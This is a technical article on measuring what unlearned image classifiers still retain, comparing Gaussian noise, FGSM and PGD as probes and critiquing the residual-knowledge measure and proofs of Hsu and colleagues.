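# Gaussian noise, FGSM and multi-step PGD as probes of what unlearned neural networks still know

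## Unlearning, the retrained reference model and the three probes

Machine unlearning means changing a trained neural network so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain training data. The networks discussed here are mostly image classifiers, which take in an image as a list of pixel values and return one label from a fixed set, such as "airplane" or "cat". Training adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the network labels a large collection of examples correctly. Each example changes many weights, so deleting a photograph from disk does not remove its influence on the network.

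Much of the demand for unlearning comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the "right to be forgotten", lets a person require an organisation to erase their personal data without undue delay if one of several grounds applies. These grounds include withdrawn consent, unlawful processing, and data that the organisation no longer needs for its original purpose, according to *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* from Ireland's Data Protection Commission.

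It is less clear how far that right reaches into a trained network. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), concluded that models trained on personal data cannot always count as anonymous. Regulators have to decide case by case, and a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. A company can cite its model's resistance to state-of-the-art attacks as part of its evidence. Regulators can also order deletion, which may be technically complex for AI models, as Velli (2024) remarked in a commentary on the opinion. Besides privacy, Xuan and Li (2025), in *RUB*, a benchmark of unlearning methods, mention unlicensed copyrighted material and harmful capabilities as reasons for unlearning.

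### Three networks and two sets of images

The sure way to remove an example is to train a new network from scratch without it. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Threat*, call this exact unlearning and note that it takes too much computation to repeat for every request. Approximate methods alter the existing network instead. Some continue training it on the remaining data, some increase its error on the data to be deleted, and some add noise to its weights.

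The examples to be deleted form the *forget set*, and all the others form the *retain set*. Any test of unlearning involves three networks. The *original model* is trained on all the data. The *unlearned model*, written *m*, is produced by applying an unlearning method to the original. The *retrained model*, written *a*, is trained from scratch on the retain set alone and serves as the reference for correct forgetting. Researchers can train *a* for an experiment, but a company that already had it would not need *m*.

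How well the retrained model labels the forget set depends on whether that set contains part of a class or all of it. In the *sample unlearning* experiments of Hsu and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the forget set held 2,000 of the 4,000 airplane pictures used for training. The retrained model still learned from the other 2,000 and correctly labelled about nine in ten of those in the forget set, so an unlearned model that failed on all of them would have forgotten too much. In *class unlearning*, the forget set held all 4,000 airplanes, so the retrained model had none to learn from and never labelled one of them correctly.

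A model's *forget accuracy* is the share of forget-set images it labels correctly. Hsu and colleagues report one minus forget accuracy as "unlearn accuracy", while Xuan and Li call forget accuracy itself "unlearning accuracy". A high figure therefore means thorough deletion in the first paper and failed deletion in the second.

### Beside the forgotten image

Most checks on an unlearned model use the forget-set images unaltered. One check compares the forget accuracy of m with that of a. Another is the membership inference attack, which trains a second classifier to guess from a model's outputs whether an image was in the training data. Some methods also have a mathematical certificate that unlearning and retraining are equally likely, within a small margin, to produce a network with any given property.

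None of this determines how m labels an image that differs slightly from a forgotten one. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label, and two networks can place a photograph in the same region but at different distances from the border. In sample unlearning, m and a may both label a forgotten airplane correctly, but m may keep doing so after small changes that cause a to fail. After class unlearning, m may mislabel the original photograph but correctly label a slightly altered copy. Hsu and colleagues give the example of someone who opts out of a payment system based on face or palm recognition. If traces of their data remain, an attacker might craft a slightly changed image of that person that the system accepts.

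They also argue mathematically that such differences are unavoidable. The argument assumes that all inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and that m and a disagree (give an input different labels) on at least half of its surface. In high dimensions, almost every point of a sphere lies close to any region that large. With d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, at least 84% of the sphere lies within a distance of 0.03 of the region, and all but less than one part in seven million lies within 0.1. Nearly every input would therefore have a point of disagreement close to it.

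The geometry is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the "inevitable" in the paper's abstract. The proof starts by assuming disagreement on half the sphere, which is a lot, even if most points on the sphere look nothing like photographs. It also uses an upper bound on a probability, established in an earlier lemma, as a lower bound. It is better to measure how much m and a differ around real forgotten images.

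### Residual knowledge

The measure that Hsu and colleagues propose looks at one kind of disagreement, in which m gives a perturbed image its right label and a does not. Take a forgotten image x with correct label y and make many slightly perturbed copies x′. The *residual knowledge* around x is

Pr[m(x′) = y] / Pr[a(x′) = y],

that is, how often the unlearned model labels the copies correctly, divided by how often the retrained model does. In practice one makes a fixed number of copies, usually 100, shows the same copies to both networks and counts. If m is right on 90 of 100 copies and a on 60, the ratio is 90/60 = 1.5. On at least 30 of those copies, m gave the right label where a failed. A value above 1 suggests leftover information about the deleted image. A value below 1 means that m recognises the neighbourhood less well than a network that never trained on the image, which Hsu and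 colleagues regard as the more tolerable error.

The idea first appeared in *Are We Really Unlearning?* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2025), a paper in the "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025. The longer paper followed in the main track of NeurIPS 2025 and contains the formal definition and RURK, a method for suppressing residual knowledge.

A ratio of 1 does not show that m and a behave alike. If each is right on 60 of the 100 copies, they may be right on the same 60, or they may both be right on only 20 and disagree on the other 80. Hsu and colleagues write that disagreement approaches zero as the ratio approaches 1, but in this example, where the ratio is 1, their own inequality gives a minimum disagreement of 24%.

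Averaging also distorts the result. The figure for a whole forget set is the mean of the ratios for single images, so a few images on which *a* almost always fails can dominate it. For example, if *m* is right 10 times and *a* once on a second image, that image's ratio is 10, and the mean of its ratio and that of the image above is 5.75. Pooling the counts for both images instead gives 100 correct labels against 61, a ratio of 1.64. The problem is acute in class unlearning, because if the retrained model never gives the deleted label, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined unless a convention sets its value.

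Training involves random choices, so two networks retrained on the same retain set will differ somewhat around any given image. The retrained model scores exactly 1 only because the formula compares it with itself. Using a second retrained model as m would show how far the ratio can differ from 1 because of randomness in training alone.

### Making the copies

The definition does not specify how to perturb the image. The formulas below come from Torchattacks (Kim, 2020), the library of attack code that Hsu and colleagues used. Pixel values range from 0 to 1 from here on.

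**Gaussian noise.** The simplest probe adds a random number to every pixel value:

x′ = clip(x + τ·n).

Here n contains one independent draw for each pixel value from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Multiplying by τ sets the strength of the noise, and "clip" raises results below 0 to 0 and lowers results above 1 to 1. The Torchattacks code does little more than this. It doesn't use the network, so an experimenter can prepare the noisy copies before m exists and reuse them for every unlearning method.

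**FGSM.** The fast gradient sign method comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It relies on the network's loss ℓ(x, y), a number that is small when the network confidently gives image x the label y and large when it does not. The gradient of the loss, written ∇ℓ(x, y), is a list with one entry per pixel value: the rate at which the loss changes as that value rises. In its usual form the method computes

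x′ = clip(x + ε·sign(∇ℓ(x, y))).

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss, and obtains the gradient in one backward pass (backpropagation, also used in training). The attacker then keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel value by the full allowed amount ε in the direction that raises the loss. For example, with ε = 0.03 and gradient entries of 0.4, −0.01 and 2.3, pixel values of 0.20, 0.55 and 0.81 become 0.23, 0.52 and 0.84. The middle value moves as far as the others although it hardly affects the loss.

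If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change within the same limit could raise it more than the FGSM change does. Real networks are only roughly linear, even over short distances. Carlini and Wagner also stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that FGSM is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest perturbation that works. It is still effective. In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel value of a panda photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and the network GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon.

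**PGD.** Projected gradient descent replaces the single large step with several small ones and computes a new gradient before each. The form in general use is that of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. PGD-k, the version with k steps, runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point near the image: x₀ = x + u, where each entry of u is a uniform random number between −ε and ε. Clip to the range 0 to 1.
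2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point and move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction of its sign: z = xₜ + α·sign(∇ℓ(xₜ, y)).
3. Project: wherever a pixel value of z has strayed more than ε from its value in the original image x, bring it back to the limit. Clip again to get xₜ₊₁.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until k steps are complete.

PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can follow the loss where it curves and correct a pixel change that FGSM would have made in the wrong direction. Without the random start, and with one step of size α = ε, PGD is the same as FGSM.

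The random start gives a different copy on every run, so the outcome could depend on luck. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The runs ended at points far apart but with very similar losses, which led them to conjecture that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. The finding applies to attacks that raise the loss on the correct label, and it does not rule out stronger perturbations that gradients fail to find.

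The strength of PGD also depends on its step size. Hsu and colleagues kept α at 2/255, or about 0.008, while they varied ε. At ε = 0.03, ten steps can move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. At ε = 0.1, they cover less than half of that range, so PGD-10 is further from its full strength at large perturbation sizes than at small ones.

### What the perturbation size measures

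For FGSM and PGD, a setting of 0.03 is the largest change allowed to any pixel value (the "maximum norm"), which is about eight of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. For Gaussian noise, 0.03 is the standard deviation. Before clipping, about a third of the pixel values change by more than 0.03, and the largest change in a CIFAR-10 image is typically three to four times 0.03.

The probes can also be compared by the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. For Gaussian noise, this length is about τ times the square root of the number of values. For a CIFAR-10 image with τ = 0.03, that is 0.03 × 55.4, or about 1.7. FGSM's perturbation has the same length because it changes every value by exactly 0.03 (clipping aside), and PGD's can be as long but no longer. At equal settings, noise and FGSM therefore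 move the image about equally far, so any difference in their effect comes from the direction of the move.

Hsu and colleagues describe their noisy copies as draws from a ball of Euclidean radius τ around the image, but the library call they give uses τ as the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value. A typical copy is therefore about 55τ from the image.

The probes also need different access to the network. Gaussian noise only requires submitting images and reading the labels, which any customer of an online service could do. FGSM and PGD need the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which in practice means having the network's weights.

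### Three directions for a gradient attack

Noise has no aim, but a gradient attack always has one. With y as the correct label of the forgotten image and w as some wrong label, the single-step versions are:

| Aim | Perturbed image (before clipping) | Result if the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the forgotten label | x − ε·sign(∇ℓ(x, y)) | The model labels the image correctly |
| Towards a wrong label | x − ε·sign(∇ℓ(x, w)) | The model gives the label w |
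| Away from the correct label | x + ε·sign(∇ℓ(x, y)) | The model gives any label except y |

The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the plus and minus forms side by side. A minus sign lowers the loss for the chosen label, which makes that label more likely, and a plus sign does the opposite. PGD uses the same signs at each step. Attacks that steer towards a chosen label are called *targeted*, whether that label is the forgotten one or a wrong one, but the two cases test different things. Steering m towards the forgotten label tests whether a small change can bring the deleted label back. Steering it towards a wrong label, or simply away from the correct one, tests how reliably m recognises the image when it is perturbed. An attack towards the forgotten label tends to raise the numerator of the residual knowledge ratio, and the other attacks tend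 to lower it.

Xuan and Li work in the first direction. Their Unlearning Mapping Attack (UMA) searches for a small perturbation that brings the unlearned model's output close to the original model's output on the unchanged image. Since the original model labels nearly all its training images correctly, this amounts to steering m towards the forgotten label. The attack assumes that the attacker has full access to both networks and knows which images are in the forget set.

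Hsu and colleagues describe their FGSM and PGD attacks as targeted at a randomly chosen wrong label. The formula they print maximises the loss for that label, which would drive m away from it, but the targeted mode in the Torchattacks code reverses the sign of the loss and so drives m towards it. Because they ran the library's attacks in targeted mode, their attacks probably drove m towards the wrong label. The choice of target also limits how many different copies FGSM can produce. With no random start, it returns the same image every time for the same target. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong labels for each photograph, so 100 runs on one photograph would yield at most nine distinct copies.

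Hsu and colleagues computed each perturbation on m and then gave the same perturbed image to a. This treats the networks unequally, because the perturbation is based on m's gradients and affects a only to the extent that the networks are similar. Even if m and a hold equally little information about a forgotten image, an attack towards a wrong label will usually hurt m more and push the ratio below 1, while an attack towards the forgotten label will usually help m more and push it above 1. Attacking a separately with its own gradients would remove this imbalance, but m and a would then be labelling different images.

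## A linear classifier: why a gradient step moves a prediction further than noise

FGSM usually changes a network's output much more than Gaussian noise of the same length does. A short calculation explains the difference for a linear classifier.

Take a classifier with two labels, "airplane" and "cat". It multiplies each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant b:

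f(x) = w·x + b.

A positive score f(x) gives the label "airplane" and a negative score gives "cat". Images with a score of zero form a flat decision boundary. For the numbers below, the weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. Both probes have size 8/255 (about 0.031), which gives a Euclidean length of about 1.74.

### Changes that add up and changes that cancel

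FGSM aimed at "airplane" raises every pixel value with a positive weight and lowers every one with a negative weight. All 3,072 changes raise the score, by a total of ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Here ‖w‖₁ is about 24.5, so the score rises by 0.77.

Noise changes each pixel value without regard to its weight, so some changes raise the score, others lower it, and they mostly cancel. The total shift in the score is a normal random variable with mean 0 and standard deviation τ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Here ‖w‖₂ is about 0.55, so a typical shift is 0.017.

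FGSM therefore moves the score ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times as far as a typical draw of noise of the same size. This ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the weights or the size of the probes. For Gaussian weights in d dimensions, it is about √(2d/π), or 44 for a CIFAR image. For other weights, it ranges from 1, if the classifier uses a single pixel value, to √d ≈ 55, if all weights have the same magnitude.

Only movement at right angles to the boundary changes the score. The FGSM step has a length of 1.74, and its component in that direction is 1.39, or about 80% of its length. For a typical noise draw, that component is less than 2% of the length, and the rest of the movement is parallel to the boundary.

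Drawing more noise samples helps very little. A tenth of the FGSM shift is 4.4 standard deviations of the noise shift, and only about one draw in 200,000 reaches it. Hsu and colleagues use 100 noisy copies per image. The best of 100 draws typically reaches 2.5 standard deviations, or 6% of the FGSM shift. The odds of matching the full FGSM shift are below one in 10⁴⁰⁰.

Suppose a forgotten airplane image has a score of 0.2. Its Euclidean distance from the boundary is 0.2/0.55 = 0.36. FGSM aimed at "cat" changes its label with ε = 0.008, about two brightness levels. Ignoring clipping, noise would need a standard deviation of 0.36, more than a third of the pixel range, to change the label of one copy in six.

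Goodfellow and colleagues had already observed that zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any weight vector. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of their linear classifier (logistic regression), which told handwritten 3s from 7s, from 1.6% to 99%. They also trained neural networks on digits with random noise added. For one network, the noise was exactly ±ε on every pixel, which made it the same length as an FGSM perturbation. FGSM images still fooled that network 86.2% of the time, because the random perturbations had almost never pointed close to the direction that most increases the loss. The rate was 89.4% for a network trained without noise and 17.9% for one trained on FGSM images.

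### From linear models to deep networks

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) showed in *Robustness of classifiers* that the same square root of the dimension applies to more general classifiers under certain conditions. They compared the shortest perturbation that changes a label with the shortest one confined to a random subspace of s dimensions. For linear classifiers, the second is longer by a factor of about √(d/s). When s = 1, the perturbation must lie along one random line, and the factor is about √d. When s is 1% of d, an attacker who optimises within the subspace needs a perturbation only about ten times the shortest possible.

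The factor is less exact for pure noise than for large subspaces because some random lines run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it very far away. In the two-label example, half of all random lines meet the boundary at more than 82 times the shortest distance, although √d is 55.

For curved boundaries, the theorem holds if the curvature is small enough. The condition is strict at s = 1. In 3,072 dimensions, the tightest bend in the boundary must have a radius at least 15,360 times the image's distance from the boundary. Fawzi and colleagues considered curvature difficult to measure in so many dimensions, so they drew two-dimensional sections of the boundary instead. These looked nearly flat except where the regions of three labels met.

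Their main experiment covered four networks, including one trained on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images each. The measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted distances. But the smallest subspace had a hundredth of the input dimensions, about 31 for CIFAR-10, so the experiment did not test pure noise.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) filled that gap in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. When the limit applies to each pixel value, as in FGSM, their factor between noise and worst-case perturbations is of the order of ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, the ratio in the example above. For a deep network, the gradient at the nearest point on the decision boundary replaces w. They tested the prediction on 200 ImageNet photographs with VGG-19 by finding the noise level at which 1.5% of noisy copies change label. The prediction fitted well for several kinds of noise.

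The prediction fitted less well when Franceschi and colleagues added Gaussian noise only to nearly white pixels. For images with many such pixels, changing the network's classification sometimes took more noise than the predicted upper limit. They suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so the boundary's direction is not random relative to those pixels. An average over all directions can therefore be misleading for a particular type of image.

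*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves a related result about the loss instead of the label. In linear regression with Gaussian inputs, the increase in loss from random perturbations goes to zero as the dimension grows, while the increase from adversarial perturbations does not.

The same calculation can be reversed to estimate the distance to the boundary from the error rate under noise. If the boundary is flat and 1% of noisy copies change label, the boundary lies 2.33τ from the image, because a normal draw exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares such estimates with the distances at which PGD found an error. In two illustrated cases, the estimates were 0.081 and 0.246, and PGD found errors at 0.159 and 0.189, respectively. The estimates are close enough to be useful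 but can be wrong by a factor of two.

A noise probe that uses 100 noisy copies at τ = 0.031 will therefore usually miss a flat boundary in an unlearned network if it is much more than 0.07 from the forgotten image. FGSM in the linear example reaches boundaries up to 1.39 away.

### When extra gradient steps help

On a linear classifier with two labels, PGD-10 produces the same image as FGSM. The gradient of the loss is always a multiple of w, so its signs are the same at every point and every step moves in the same direction. Ten steps of 2/255 are enough to move every pixel value to the end of its allowed range, where FGSM puts it in one step. With ten labels, the gradient can change direction even in a linear model, because it mixes the labels' weight vectors in proportions that depend on the current probabilities.

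Curvature makes the gradient change along the way. Let u and v be the changes to two pixel values, in units of ε, and suppose the loss rises by

3u + v − 2uv.

At the start, both gradient entries are positive (3 and 1), so FGSM sets u = v = 1 and raises the loss by 2. But once u passes 0.5, raising v lowers the loss, so FGSM changes that pixel in the wrong direction. PGD, starting from the original image with steps of 0.25, begins lowering v at that point. After nine steps it reaches u = 1, v = −1, which raises the loss by 4.

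Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) contains evidence against that explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, and a straight line between two images crosses several of the pieces. Lines in the FGSM direction crossed significantly more pieces than lines in random directions. The linear approximation that FGSM relies on is therefore less accurate in the FGSM direction than in random directions, so PGD may improve on FGSM.

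Later studies of decision boundaries are consistent with this. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows cross-sections of one network's boundary near one image. The boundary is strongly curved in some planes and flat in others, and it is far from the image in a plane of two random directions. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the curvature directly in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, using a method that corrects earlier estimates. For each test image, they searched networks trained on CIFAR-10 for a series of perpendicular directions in which the boundary was closest. Curvature was notably larger within those adversarial directions than within random ones.

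This supports the flatness that Fawzi and colleagues needed for noise, though it does not establish their very strict condition. It also means that flatness along random directions is poor evidence that one gradient step is enough. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundaries of ordinarily trained networks tend to bend away from the image, which makes noise even less likely to cross them than a flat model would suggest. Training on adversarial images flattened the boundaries, and the training method affected their shape more than the architecture did. An unlearning method that trains on perturbed images may therefore change how much PGD gains over FGSM, regardless of its effect on what the network remembers.

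### Adding the retrained model

The analysis so far covers only one classifier. Residual knowledge depends on two, and a perturbation that moves one classifier's prediction a long way may move the other's just as far.

Let the unlearned model m and the retrained model a both be linear, each with weights of standard deviation 0.01. Training on nearly the same data makes the models similar, so let the correlation between their weights be 0.9. The table shows the change in each score for a perturbation of size 8/255. The gap is m's score minus a's.

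| Probe | Change in m's score | Change in a's score | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, typical draw | ±0.017 | ±0.017 | ±0.008 |
| FGSM on m, towards "airplane" | +0.77 | +0.69 | +0.08 |
| FGSM on m, towards "cat" | −0.77 | −0.69 | −0.08 |
| FGSM on the gap | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.34 |

Suppose both models give a forgotten airplane a score of 0.10. If FGSM steers m towards "cat", both scores become negative and both models are wrong. If it steers m towards "airplane", both models stay right. The models agree in both cases, although the attack moved m's score by more than seven times its starting value. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the same effect in networks, where one adversarial image often fools several classifiers, including ones trained on different subsets of the data.

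The bottom row uses a different perturbation, ε·sign(w_m − w_a), where w_m and w_a are the two sets of weights. It moves m's score much less than ordinary FGSM does, but moves a's score the other way. The airplane ends with a score of 0.27 from m and −0.07 from a, so m recognises it and a does not. Residual knowledge is meant to detect this kind of disagreement.

Gaussian noise can reveal more than FGSM because it can be weak enough to leave the difference between the models visible. Suppose m gives the airplane a score of 0.03 and a gives it a score of 0. Under Gaussian noise, m is right on about 96 of 100 copies and a on about 50, so the residual knowledge is 1.9. If FGSM steers m towards "cat", both models are wrong and the ratio is 0/0, while steering m towards "airplane" makes both right and the ratio 1.

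For deep networks, an attack on the difference would search for an image x′ near x that makes

ℓ_a(x′, y) − ℓ_m(x′, y)

as large as possible, where ℓ_m and ℓ_a are the two models' losses on the forgotten label y. That lowers m's loss and raises a's. Because both networks are curved, PGD is the natural way to do it. The attacker needs gradients from both networks, not just from m as in the experiments of Hsu and colleagues.

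A successful attack on the difference would not by itself prove that m remembers anything. Snapp and Shamir (2021), in *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks*, found that models with the same design, settings and training data still give different predictions on unseen examples, even when the model has a single nonlinearity and the data are very simple. As *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) illustrates, two models can be equally accurate and still disagree on every input that falls between their decision boundaries. An attack on the difference searches for those inputs. Here too, replacing m with a second retrained network would show how much of the attack's success comes from randomness in training alone.

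### Two propositions about certified unlearning

Hsu and colleagues reach a more general conclusion by theory: adversarial images can distinguish m from a even if the unlearning method has a mathematical certificate. The certificate concerns random networks, since both unlearning and retraining involve chance. Write M and A for the random outcomes of the two procedures. For every set of possible networks, the chance that M falls in the set must be at most e^γ times the chance that A does, plus δ, and the same must hold with M and A exchanged. Small values of γ and δ make a strong certificate. (Hsu and colleagues write ε instead of γ, but ε already stands for the perturbation size here.)

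Both of their propositions contain the factor

2δ/(1 − e^−γ).

With γ = 1 and δ = 0.00001, it is about 0.00003.

Proposition 1 concerns the adversarial images that an attack produces from the two networks. With a probability equal to this factor, it states, the chance that the image falls in any given set differs between M and A by a factor of at least e^2γ, or 7.4 in the example. Proposition 2 adds the geometry of the sphere described earlier. If M and A agree on at most half of the sphere, then with at least the probability

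[2δ/(1 − e^−γ)] × {1 − O[√(π/8)·exp(−2γ − (d−1)τ²/2)]}

they disagree on a given image or on some point within τ of it. The letter O stands for an unspecified constant multiple. If that constant is 1, d is 3,072 and τ is 0.03, the part in braces is 0.98 and the whole expression is 0.000031. Taken at face value, the "inevitable" disagreement comes with a guaranteed probability of about one in 32,000.

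Even that figure does not follow. It rests on a lemma, A.1 in Hsu and colleagues, about networks that are more than e^2γ times as likely under one procedure as under the other. Take the set Z of networks that are that much more likely to come from retraining. By the certificate,

Pr[A in Z] ≤ e^γ·Pr[M in Z] + δ.

By the choice of Z, Pr[M in Z] is less than e^−2γ·Pr[A in Z]. Putting this in gives

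Pr[A in Z] < e^−γ·Pr[A in Z] + δ,

and so Pr[A in Z] is less than δ/(1 − e^−γ). Similar steps for the opposite case lead to the total of 2δ/(1 − e^−γ). The lemma thus establishes that such lopsided networks turn up with a probability of *at most* 0.00003. In the proofs of both propositions, Hsu and colleagues use the same number as the probability that they *do* turn up. A ceiling on a probability is compatible with its being zero.

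The error shows up in a simple case where a company "unlearns" by retraining from scratch with a new random seed. M and A then have the same distribution, so each network is as likely under M as under A, and lopsided networks do not exist. The certificate holds for any γ and δ. But Proposition 1 gives a positive probability of 0.00003 for γ = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and an impossible probability of 1.27 for the very loose choice γ = 1 and δ = 0.4.

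Other details point the same way:

- Proposition 1 is supposed to hold for every set of images. For the set of all images, both chances are 1, and they cannot differ by a factor of 7.4. In the proof, the attack contributes the same factor to both sides and cancels, so the argument is really about the networks and has nothing to do with adversarial images.
- As γ grows and the certificate gets weaker, the factor 2δ/(1 − e^−γ) falls towards 2δ. Hsu and colleagues call 2δ its upper bound, but it is the lower one.
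- They also conclude that the factor vanishes when γ and δ go to zero together. If δ = kγ, the limit in their footnote is 2k.

Proposition 2 also depends on Lemma A.3, which concerns how often M and A disagree on an image. The lemma's proof repeats the mistake about the ceiling, and it also wrongly counts every pair of networks with different weights as disagreeing on the image's label. Two separately trained networks practically never have identical weights, yet they give most ordinary photographs the same label.

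The certificate also limits disagreement on perturbed images. Let p be the chance that two independently retrained networks disagree on the image an attack produces, even if the attack has access to both. If one of them is replaced by an independent draw of M, the certificate guarantees that the chance of disagreement is at most e^γ·p + δ. With γ = 1 and p = 5%, that is 13.6% plus δ. The bound holds because, as Hsu and colleagues note, any computation performed on the networks, including an attack, preserves the certificate. It allows M and A to disagree more often than two retrained networks would, but does not imply that they will, and it does not apply to the many unlearning methods that have no certificate.

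### Agreement on half of the sphere

Hsu and colleagues describe Proposition 2's condition, agreement on at most half of the sphere, as easy to satisfy with more than two labels. That is true of the condition in the theorem it is modelled on, from *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018). That theorem requires one label to cover at most half of the sphere. Since the labels divide the sphere between them, only one can cover more than half, so of ten labels, at least nine must satisfy the condition.

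Agreement between two models is different, because they can agree on all ten labels at once. Two linear classifiers whose boundaries pass through the centre of the sphere disagree on a fraction of the sphere equal to the angle between their weight vectors divided by 180°. With the correlation of 0.9 used above, the angle is about 26° and they disagree on 14% of the sphere. They would disagree on half only if their weights were uncorrelated, as if the two models had learned nothing in common.

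The retrained and unlearned networks also agree on far more than half of real photographs. The retrained CIFAR-10 network of Hsu and colleagues labelled 93.3% of the test images correctly, and the least accurate of their unlearned networks labelled 86.0% correctly. These two networks must therefore have given the same correct label to at least 79% of the images. This does not establish whether the condition holds for the sphere as a whole.

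The geometric argument can still hold when the region of disagreement is smaller, because the inequality behind it applies to regions of any size. If the disagreement covers 14% of the sphere, at least about 73% of all points lie within 0.03 of it. A uniformly mid-grey CIFAR image has a length of 27.7 in pixel values, so a distance of 0.03 on the unit sphere corresponds to a move of 0.83 in the original image, about half the length of the FGSM perturbation at 8/255.

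A more serious problem is that real images are not spread evenly over the sphere. Shafahi and colleagues account for this in their theorem with a factor, the highest density of images of a class relative to an even spread. If images crowd into a small part of the space, the factor is huge and the theorem guarantees nothing useful. In the corresponding step of their proof, Hsu and colleagues use the probability that the two models agree, which gives no information about where images lie. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) likewise ties the growth of adversarial examples with dimension to a bounded density. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the sphere result "a warning about geometry", not a proof about real images.

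Hsu and colleagues suggest that their result extends to the unit cube, which contains the images whose pixel values are between 0 and 1. The bounds of Shafahi and colleagues give limited support for that. For changes of at most 0.03 per pixel value, their general formula gives a probability below zero, which guarantees nothing. For changes of Euclidean length 1.74, it can give a strong guarantee, but only if the images of a class occupy more than about one part in two billion of the cube.

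High input dimension alone does not explain why a classifier is easy to fool. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits to 56 × 56 pixels, or 3,136 values, slightly more than in a CIFAR-10 image. Classifiers for the enlarged digits were still far harder to fool than classifiers for CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the greater variety of the CIFAR photographs, and they call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed".

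## Gaussian noise around forgotten images

The main experiment of Hsu and colleagues measures residual knowledge with Gaussian noise on three collections of photographs. In each they deleted half of the training images of one class, which makes this sample unlearning:

- **Small CIFAR-5** contains 200 training images from each of the first five CIFAR-10 classes. The forget set is 100 airplanes.
- **CIFAR-10** is the full collection, less a fifth of the training images kept for validation. The forget set is the 2,000 airplanes described earlier.
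- **ImageNet-100** contains 1,300 larger photographs for each of 100 classes. The forget set is half of one class.

The experiments used ResNet-18 for the two CIFAR datasets and the larger ResNet-50 for ImageNet-100. They included 100 noisy copies of each forgotten image at each of several noise levels, up to τ = 0.031.

The paper's main text says that the original and retrained models for small CIFAR-5 started without pre-trained weights, but the appendix says that both started from a network trained on the full CIFAR-10 collection. The 100 forgotten airplanes were drawn from that collection, so the retrained model, which serves as the reference, had probably been trained on most of them. Any trace that survived would raise the denominator of the ratio and make residual knowledge look smaller than it is. The CIFAR-10 models don't have this problem.

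### Which methods stay above 1

NTK, named after the neural tangent kernel, is the most informative method on small CIFAR-5. It replaces the network with a linear approximation and calculates a single change to the weights that should undo the forgotten images' influence. NTK did well by the usual measures, labelling 93% of the forgotten images correctly, against about 92% for the retrained models, and keeping the original model's accuracy on test images. But its residual knowledge stayed above 1, which Hsu and colleagues attribute to effects that a linear approximation ignores. The residual knowledge of their own method, RURK, stayed near 1 for τ below 0.01 and fell below 1 at higher noise levels.

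They compared more methods on CIFAR-10, where the retrained model labelled 90.5% of the forgotten airplanes correctly and the original model all of them.

| Method | What it does to the original model | Forget accuracy | Residual knowledge under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD | Continues training on the retain set | 100% | Above 1, like the original |
| CF-k | Does the same for the last layers only | 100% | Above 1, like the original |
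| EU-k | Resets the last layers and retrains them | 98.9% | Similar course to RURK |
| NGD | Continues training, with random noise in every update | 89.3% | Similar course to RURK |
| SCRUB | Trains a copy to match the original on the retain set and differ on the forget set | 87.6% | Similar course to RURK |
| NegGrad+ | Lowers the loss on the retain set and raises it on the forget set | 86.0% | Similar course to RURK |
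| RURK | Does the same, and also raises the loss on perturbed forget-set images | 85.4% | Near 1, then below |
| GA | Raises the loss on the forget set | 38.6% | Below 1 even without noise |
| SSD | Shrinks weights that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set | 33.6% | Below 1 even without noise |

NGD and EU-k don't use the forgotten images, yet their ratios differed from the original network's. Both methods disrupt the weights, NGD by adding noise and EU-k by resetting layers, while GD and CF-k keep training a network that already fits the retain set. Disruption is enough to lower the ratio, whether or not it removes anything specific to the forgotten images. These results count against the conclusion Hsu and colleagues draw from GD and CF-k, that a method needs access to the forgotten images.

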